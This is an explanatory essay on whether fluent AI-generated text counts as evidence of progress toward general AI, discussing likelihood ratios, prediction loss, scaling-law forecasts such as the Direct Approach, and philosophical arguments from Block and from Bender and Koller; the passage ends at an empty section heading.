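# Fluent AI Output and Observers' Impressions as Evidence of Progress Toward General AI

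## The inference from impressive text to general intelligence

Many people judge how far artificial intelligence has come by reading what it writes. When a program writes a good essay, some astonished readers conclude that AI with human-level general ability is near. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means roughly AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers dispute the definition, and whether AGI has been reached depends on which one is used. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed in September 2026 that the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

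The inference has a long history. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation, and users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, credited it with an understanding it did not have. Language models revived the inference. In a single sentence of *Implications of GPT-2*, a 2019 forum post, the writer reported being impressed by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and concluded that a future version might prove decisive for AI safety. The writer suggested that if such a model could write one side of a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, people could set many simulated safety researchers to work on the problem. One person who replied doubted that GPT-2 was any step towards passing a strong version of the test.

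The systems are now far stronger, and the question has become more serious. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked whether Anthropic's newest model was AGI, which he defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer. He answered "almost". He had to supply the definition and the tests himself because the field has no agreed measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain that this gap "fuels subjective claims", and that people often underestimate today's tools as well as overhype them.

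### The chain of inference

A reader forms an impression of a text that a model produced and draws from it a claim about the system's ability. People then use that claim to infer how fast AI is progressing, and use the inferred pace to make a forecast, such as a date for AGI. Any of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right.

The text a user reads seldom comes from a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat interface. Burnell and colleagues compare the software around a model to a calculator used by a person, and it is an open question how much of the result to credit to the person. They also warn that the same system can give very different results when someone repeats a task. A sample that someone chose to share may therefore make the system look more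 capable than it is.

Even a representative text can mislead, because fluency and truth are separate qualities. A text is fluent if it is grammatical, coherent and stylistically apt, whether or not it is accurate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its judge, a language model, not to penalise false or implausible claims when scoring fluency.

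A reader may also judge one text correctly but misjudge the system that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, describes AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answered graduate-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Even an accurate view of current abilities and the recent pace of progress does not settle how fast AI will improve. The same report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

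Observers can underrate a system as well as overrate it. Mollick asked the model to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and the first attempt was accurate but joyless. After some criticism, the model fixed the problems in minutes. An observer who saw only the first version would have rated the system too low, though Mollick could not always tell whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault.

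### How a language model comes to write well

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Developers build a neural network from layers of simple connected units. Instead of writing its rules by hand, they use an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network predicts badly. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

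Pre-training pushes hard towards fluency. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token of real text on average, and low cross-entropy seems close to what readers mean by fluent. For *ContextBench* (2025), five annotators rated sentences in 80 story passages for how natural they sounded. The rank correlation between their average ratings and low cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Eighty passages from one task make a small sample, but the result suggests that fluency is close to what pre-training optimises, and so should be expected in a trained model.

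Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples. They may also reward it for outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, they may reward it for correct answers. Human feedback complicates the inference from impressions, because people's favourable impressions of the model are then partly a result of training it for their approval.

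Rewards for correct answers train for accuracy rather than fluency, and they have mattered more recently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, including in "reasoning" systems, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The report gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube", explained line by line how each clue fitted, and added that it was a clever play on words. Its answer reads at least as smoothly as the correct one from a reasoning system, which considered a pencil and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

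### Level, generality and trajectory

A reader impressed by a text may take it as evidence of how well the system does that task (its level), how wide a range of tasks the system can do (its generality), or how fast AI is improving (AI's trajectory). People switch between these conclusions without noticing.

A system can perform well without being general, and the reverse is also true. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework grades systems on both performance and generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definitions, which treat performance as depth, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches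 a set standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the framework classes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

Writing is a harder case than Go because people write about everything. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that skill alone, however exceptional, does not make a system intelligent. We do not call a calculator intelligent, and we would hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent if it excelled only at language. On this account, evidence that a chatbot's capability extends beyond language counts in its favour. Mollick looked for such evidence by having the model turn a small keyboard into a game console, plan a business and carry out a piece of economic research. On a first read, he found the research paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It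 also ran to 182 pages, and the model had not preregistered the study, although he had asked it to. These are one expert's impressions, without a scoring procedure, but they offer evidence about generality that no number of essays would.

A public quarrel in November 2026 shows what happens when people confuse an AI's level of ability with its generality. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, in collaboration with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared in a post that superintelligence had arrived, but offered no specific evidence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving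 cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. If the proof holds up, it would be evidence of extraordinary ability in one field, and the lack of self-driving cars would not count against that. LeCun's objection does have some force against the claim that AI has become generally intelligent.

Estimating the rate of AI progress requires at least two measurements, made on the same scale at different dates. A single essay, however brilliant, is consistent with rapid progress, slow progress, or a peak that AI has already reached. Progress often feels fast to readers only because the output exceeds their expectations. For example, someone who last tried a chatbot three years ago will see three years of progress in one afternoon.

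For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Researchers could estimate a rate because they measured successive systems on a common scale. The rate applies to software tasks, and extending it to general ability requires a further argument.

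### How much a fluent sample should change a belief

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and that the ratio measures by how much. The absolute size of either probability is irrelevant, so an observation that is nearly certain if a claim is true is still almost worthless as evidence for it when the observation is also nearly certain if the claim is false.

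The classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and to Neyman and Pearson, rejects this, and the statisticians known as likelihoodists would restrict it to cases where the probabilities are objective. Nobody has objective probabilities for claims about AGI. The ratio is still useful there because an observer who uses it must state how likely the same text would be from a system that lacked the ability in question.

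Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system can plan a long research project, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The system then produces a fluent text on the subject. The observer would expect such a text with probability 0.95 if the system has the capability and 0.80 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise to about 0.30 and the observer's estimate rises from 20% to about 23%.

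Suppose the observer instead uses a held-out test, whose problems did not appear in the system's training. A system with the capability passes with probability 0.7, and a system without it passes with probability 0.1. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises the odds to 1.75 and the observer's belief that the system has the capability to about 64%.

| Observation (all figures invented) | Probability if capability present | Probability if absent | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
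|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent sample | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Garbled sample | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Held-out test passed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 64% |
| Held-out test failed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 8% |

On these figures, a garbled sample would have changed the observer's estimate much more than the fluent one did. A lack of fluency is stronger evidence against general intelligence than fluency is for it. More fluent samples add little. It would take twelve to outweigh one passed test even if each counted as fresh evidence, and they don't, because after one fluent text from a system, everybody expects the next to be fluent too.

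Passing the test is strong evidence because a system without the capability would have only a 0.1 probability of passing. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets to keep that probability low. If the answers had leaked into the training data, such a system could pass from memory, and a pass would be only slightly stronger evidence than the essay.

The figure of 0.80 for the essay can change over time. If hardly any machine without the capability could write well, so that the figure was 0.05, the same essay would have raised the observer's belief from 20% to about 83%. Fluent writing becomes weaker evidence of a capability as more systems that lack the capability learn to write fluently.

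Economists have measured a similar change in human writing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, a proposal tailored to the job predicted that the applicant would complete the work. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterward, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the same platform's AI writing tool and helps explain why. Workers who had already written well-tailored letters gained less from the tool than others, so the letters became more alike.

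*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three large preprint archives. Among papers written without AI help, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue, but the relationship reversed among papers that showed statistical signs of AI assistance. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The paper does not claim to establish cause, its AI detector was applied only to abstracts, and its data end in June 2024. Complex prose also differs somewhat from fluent prose. Both this work and the studies of job applications concern what a text reveals about a person, so they cannot establish how much a text reveals about a machine. They do show a signal losing its value once people who lack the underlying quality can easily produce it.

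For AI systems, the disagreement is about how often a system without general ability would write this well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task because predicting the next word demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. If he is right, systems without general ability should rarely be fluent, and fluency is strong evidence of that ability. By contrast, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that models reproduce patterns in text without access to the world the text describes. He uses the word "epistemia" for the reader's mistake of taking plausible language for knowledge. On his view, we should expect fluent essays even from a system with no judgement. Who is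 closer to the truth depends on what a model has to learn in order to predict text well.

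## What learning to predict text requires of a model

Part of the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Quattrociocchi can be studied through measurement, because developers use a single number, the cross-entropy loss, to track how well a model predicts text. It is hard to work out how much ability a model needs to reach a given loss.

### Loss, perplexity and the entropy of text

To compute the loss, a developer runs the model over real text and records the probability q that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

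L = −(1/n) × [ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ]

The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2 (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, its losses would be 0.69, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, an average of 2.0, with most of the total coming from the third token. Perplexity converts the average loss L into a number that is easier to interpret, e^L if the loss is in nats or 2^L if it is in bits. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

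No model can bring the loss down to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. If p stands for the true probabilities of the possible continuations and q for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. It is also called the reducible loss, since better training can shrink it. If a text reports fair coin tosses, a perfect predictor gives heads and tails 0.5 each and has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 is reducible.

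Nobody can observe the entropy of ordinary language directly. Researchers infer it from the way the loss flattens out as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted such a curve in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. If the formula is right and E is the entropy of the text, the other two terms add up to the reducible loss.

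### Why the last reductions in loss may be the hardest

A model picks up the features of text roughly in order of how much they lower the loss, and spelling, grammar and style come early. Gwern Branwen built an argument on this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. The essay gives approximate losses in bits per character:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What its samples look like |
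|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random characters |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur | Gibberish |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | Correct spelling, no sense |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together | Still no sense |
| About 2 | Some word order and grammar | Sentences begin to mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns, genres | Human-sounding for a few sentences |
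| About 0.7 | Whatever people use to predict text | Indistinguishable from human writing |

By the time a model's samples sound human, most of the possible improvement in its average loss has already happened, and the remaining mistakes add little to that average. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that hasn't learned how pronouns work has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds far less still, but a model that avoids that kind of error has to keep track of what is happening in the story. Branwen concludes that the last bits of loss are the "deepest", and that removing them takes most of what we call intelligence.

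A model could lower its loss by memorising instead. Branwen responds with the example of arithmetic. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so memorising works better at first. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough data the most efficient way to predict sums is to add. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis extends this to everything else. It predicts that as ever larger networks of a suitable design are trained on enough varied data, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict the data.

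In the essay, Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This looks wrong, because the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter than a half. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, because a smaller drop in loss accompanied the same jump in ability.

As Branwen concedes, the argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that real training will reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, or the model might keep learning facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. Branwen found the argument logically impeccable but "too much like a magic trick" to be convincing, until GPT-3 arrived.

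Agüera y Arcas has good grounds for his claim if he means that perfect prediction would require a great deal of knowledge and reasoning. But a model can produce text that sounds right while still lacking most of what it would need to reduce its prediction loss by the last fraction of a bit. Readers therefore can't judge from the sound of a sample how much of that knowledge and reasoning the model has.

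### The 2019 dispute over GPT-2

GPT-2 produced text of this kind. In *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander held that intelligence is fundamentally predictive modelling, so a program that learns to predict text has made a start on general intelligence. He did not think GPT-2 had got far. In a passage quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude*, he rated the best AI of 2019 about level with a brain running at 5% capacity. OpenAI's paper on the model, Radford (2019), gave some support to the idea that prediction leads to other skills. Its results suggested that language systems could learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text, without separate training for each one.

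In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin reported that the samples all looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In a Tolkien pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists reconstruct his brain with a sample from his chest, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. Constantin herself found a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, obviously absurd, but thought one on video games, which didn't interest her, seemed fine.

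Constantin concluded that OpenAI had built something that could pass a Turing test against people "on autopilot". She added that she could not tell from conversation which job applicants could solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters said they usually could tell, and she conceded that her experience might be less universal than she had assumed. She also suggested that machine learning at the time was generally incapable of explicit reasoning.

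GPT-3 was the first big test of Alexander's side. It was 117 times as large as GPT-2 but was still trained only to predict the next token. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's email of July 2020 as *GPT-3, etc*. The email described users who had got GPT-3 to write code and act as a pharmacology tutor. The reader was increasingly convinced that Alexander was right. He had expected to wait 20 to 50 years for AGI, but could now imagine future textbooks dating the first preliminary AGI to 2020 or 2021. He based this on conversations that enthusiasts had chosen to post, so his impression is much weaker evidence than GPT-3's performance on the tasks themselves.

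Later models gave stronger support to Alexander's view that the method could improve much further. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of the GPT family by Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Constantin was right about the quality of GPT-2's text and about how people read it, but her remark about reasoning is now out of date, since systems that work through intermediate steps can answer graduate-level science questions. Her point about readers has held up better. The review lists hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false, among the limitations that persisted in every generation from GPT-3 to GPT-5. A skimming reader is no better placed to notice such errors now than in 2019, and a careful one may have to know the subject.

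### People are worse than small models at predicting text

Branwen treats human performance, at about 0.7 bits per character, as a target that models had not yet reached. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same task. They paid 60 people to guess each token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

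Some of that gap comes from the format, because tokens are often fragments of words and the participants had not studied how the software splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues looked only at whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably, though they could not tell how much of the change was due to the fragments.

Developers train models to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to pick the likeliest one, so the team also tried to measure human perplexity. Since nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, 54 participants instead saw pairs of candidates, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, the team estimated that people have a higher perplexity than that small model. This result is shakier than the first because participants had only 11 probabilities to choose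 from, some found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities. It is still better evidence than an earlier estimate that put human perplexity at 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure came from fitting a curve to judges' ratings of much weaker models and extending it far beyond the data.

People write better than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. When a local news story is about to name the winning candidate, the reporter knows the name, but the predictor has to divide probability among thousands of surnames. A model can therefore predict much better by knowing which names are common, without writing more coherently. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly notes that the models may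 have outpredicted people by storing more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

So "human-level loss" is a bad milestone. On this evidence, small models had passed it by 2019, when GPT-2 was still writing text in which day turned to dusk in the morning. Forecasters who extrapolate a loss curve need a different point on it as their target.

### The Direct Approach: from loss to a judge's verdict

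Matthew Barnett once forecast AI by extending a trend in perplexity until it crossed an estimate of the human level. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he explains why he abandoned this method. He had equated the human level with the entropy of text, which is E in the scaling law, and according to that law a model reaches E only with infinite computation. The useful threshold had to be slightly above E, and he needed a way to estimate how far.

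The answer that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose is to ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model from a person. They call the method the Direct Approach. It starts with an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly and begins with even odds. For each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, or equivalently adds its logarithm. When the text is human, each token adds D(p‖q) to the total on average, and that is the reducible loss. The judge stops on reaching the chosen level of confidence. For 99% confidence the odds must reach 99 to 1, so the number of tokens is about

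n ≈ ln(99) / D(p‖q)

With a reducible loss of 0.05 nats per token, the judge needs 4.6/0.05, or about 92 tokens. Allowing for the one time in a hundred that the judge stops at the wrong answer lowers this to about 90. Halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs.

Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a "slowdown factor" that divides the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example, a judge 50 times slower than the ideal one needs about 4,600 tokens, close to the length of a scientific paper. On this approach, if expert judges could not reliably tell a model's papers from real ones over that length, the model could do the work that goes into writing such papers.

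Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses central scaling-law values of A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, these values imply a reducible loss of about 0.23 nats. An ideal judge would need around 20 tokens to tell such a model's text from human writing. A human expert, whom Epoch AI's median estimate makes 53.1 times slower, would need about 1,100. On these values, making the model's text pass as human for ten times as many tokens takes about three million times as much computation, even if developers divide it optimally between a bigger model and more data.

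The method assumes that an AI is competent if its work can't be distinguished from a human expert's. For example, *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) argues that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a code repository, then the AI can program. This seems right, provided that the judge can run the code. But a competent system may still be distinguishable from a human. It could, for instance, play superb Go in a way that no human would. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the computation required. Today's chatbots have a recognisable style that may identify them within a paragraph, but this doesn't show whether they can do the job.

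Other assumptions look weaker. The formula treats evidence as arriving at a steady rate, token after token, but errors in reasoning don't arrive that way. A proof may read perfectly for three pages and fail at one line, and that line matters more than every slightly odd choice of word. The training loss also covers only one direction of the comparison. It measures how surprising human text is to the model, which determines how fast a judge recognises human text. It does not measure D(q‖p), which determines how fast a judge recognises the model's text. A model may therefore give reasonable probability to most human text and still write things that no person would.

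The result also depends heavily on the estimate of E, because the reducible loss is the small difference between two larger numbers. If the true reducible loss in the example were 0.03 or 0.07 instead of 0.05, the ideal judge would need 153 or 66 tokens, respectively. The scaling law comes from internet text. A reader of Barnett's post asked what would happen if developers ran out of new scientific papers and then added text that had little to do with science. The average loss might keep falling without any gain in scientific ability. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are extending the law over many orders of magnitude, and that it strictly applies only to the models and data used to derive it.

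Epoch AI took the slowdown factor from an internal poll, with a range from about 10 to 290, and described it as perhaps the most subjective input. Barnett suggests setting it instead by judging for how long Chinchilla seems able to reason coherently. If it seems able to do so for a tweet but not for a short blog post, the chart gives a factor of at least 10 but below 50. The estimated computation requirement then depends on an impression of the model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed measuring the factor with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. Researchers could then compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's.

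Epoch AI's default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, by 2030. Much of that estimate depends on assumptions unrelated to language. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's assumptions with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, and attributes most of the difference in their results to growth in spending and algorithmic progress. Barnett himself thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. Its lasting value is probably the formula, which shows how much a claim about "human-like text" depends on the length of the text and the skill of the reader.

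### Ability that does not show in the prose

The Direct Approach estimates how much computation a model would need to match people by copying their writing, but it doesn't assume that developers will train models this way. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, especially on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks each result, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This kind of training doesn't require the model's loss on ordinary text to fall.

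A model can get much better at solving a problem while its text changes very little. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a certain problem from 2% to 80% (both figures are invented). The smallest possible divergence between the old and new models is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.02) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.98), or about 2.6 nats over a whole solution. If a solution runs to 2,000 tokens, that is 0.0013 nats per token, and an ideal judge would need about 3,500 tokens, nearly two full solutions, to tell the models apart with 99% confidence. Real training usually changes the text by more than this minimum, but a reader who judges by the quality of the writing could still easily miss an improvement that would show up after checking the answers to a few problems.

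Developers have moved in this direction. In 2020 Branwen wondered whether people would soon be discussing much larger models as the backbone of agents that learn and plan across thousands of tasks, such as coding. These models would be trained on video, images and robotics data as well as text. An October 2025 editorial note in the essay reads "Roughly, yes." That fits the shift towards post-training described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Afridi and colleagues argue that the later GPT models are more than larger or more accurate language models. GPT-5.4, for example, can search the web and operate a computer, and users can set how much effort it puts into reasoning. People raise that setting to get better answers to hard questions, rarely to improve grammar.

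This evidence is indirect, since neither the safety report nor the review compares one model's fluency before and after reinforcement learning. But it fits with how little room fluency had left to improve. Afridi and colleagues cite a 2020 assessment by Floridi and Chiriatti, who thought GPT-3 was significant because it could produce so much convincing, humanlike text, not because it was smart.

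## Whether performance in language shows general intelligence

Floridi and Chiriatti's conclusion about GPT-3 makes sense only if a machine can talk well without being intelligent. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block tried to prove that this is possible.

### Block's lookup table

Block argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He imagined an hour-long conversation test. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so an enormous team could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, the team might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine storing this list looks up the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second sentence. When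 the judge answers, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

The machine would pass, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's results would be excellent but would not be evidence of his skill at chess. Block allows that a machine people designed with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

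Block's lookup table would have to be absurdly large, since he puts the number of sensible conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that size doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. That seems right, but it means he has refuted only a definition. As *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports, Copeland and Proudfoot point out that Turing never offered one. Turing needed to claim only that a machine thinks if it does well on his test in the actual world.

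Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out how long a table could keep talking in the actual world. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the maximum length of conversation, before allowing for delays inside the machine, as

t = log₂(α r³) / β

Here r is the machine's radius, α is a constant for its storage density, and β is the rate at which conversation produces information. Shieber assumes 200 words a minute at 5 bits per word, which makes β about 16.7 bits per second. He also assumes, very generously, that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than any known particle. A table the size of the universe could then cover about 37 seconds of conversation, or about 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. A table a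 mile in radius with realistic storage would cover less than six seconds.

A machine that holds a good five-minute conversation cannot be Block's table, because no such table exists. The table therefore does not raise the probability, in the likelihood ratio, that an unintelligent system would converse well. Language models are not such tables either. A model the size of Chinchilla is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so it could not store all of that text, let alone a reply to every possible conversation.

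Shieber's calculation covers only pure memorising, and there may be other unintelligent ways to talk well. Block suggested a hybrid of a small table and tricks like ELIZA's, which would have to do only as well as ordinary people who get bored and misread things. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks we now have something like this. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. His argument assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the other side denies.

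One response is to include compactness in the definition of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that equals (log₂ m)/(mb) for a table of m entries of b bits each. A table with 1,024 entries of 100 bits scores about 0.0001, and the score falls as the table grows, however good its replies are. Block answered a similar proposal in 1981. He said that anyone who checks how a system produces its replies before calling it intelligent has conceded his point that behaviour alone doesn't establish whether it is intelligent.

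McDermott asks why we are so sure that the lookup table is stupid. Suppose scientists had a complete computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Software, rather than a team of writers, could then fill the table by running the model on every possible conversation and storing the results. McDermott argues that if the model had thoughts, we should be willing to attribute them to the table too, since it is only an optimised version of the same program. One can reply that the thinking happened while the software was filling the table, but his argument still weakens the inference from "it only looks things up" to "it has no intelligence".

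### The octopus on the telegraph line

People who understood English wrote the replies in Block's table. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) instead consider a system that has seen only text, as a model in pre-training has. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention is about something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering it. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn to do this.

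In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well because the messages only have to be friendly and coherent. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as the islander it replaced by answering "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it.

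The catapult episode is the most useful part of the story for anyone who judges AI by its prose. The islander finds the octopus's reply meaningful because she assumes a person sent it and works out what that person must have meant. Her satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence of the octopus's ability, whatever theory of meaning one prefers.

The claim that the octopus must fail with the bear is harder to defend. The octopus has heard two people chatting, whereas a language model has processed a great deal of text about bears, sticks and weapons. Branwen's argument about the last bits of loss implies that a model would predict such text better if it had learned which weapons work. Bender and Koller could reply, perhaps rightly, that giving good advice isn't understanding, but the advice would still save the islander. A forecaster who wants to know what AI will be able to do doesn't need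 to settle whether it understands.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and developers now train models in other ways too. Another of their examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take a program's meaning to be how it turns inputs into outputs, which the model never sees. Reinforcement learning on code supplies part of this missing information, because the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it applies to pre-training, and not obviously to a system later trained on the results of its own work.

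### Being good at language and being good at thought

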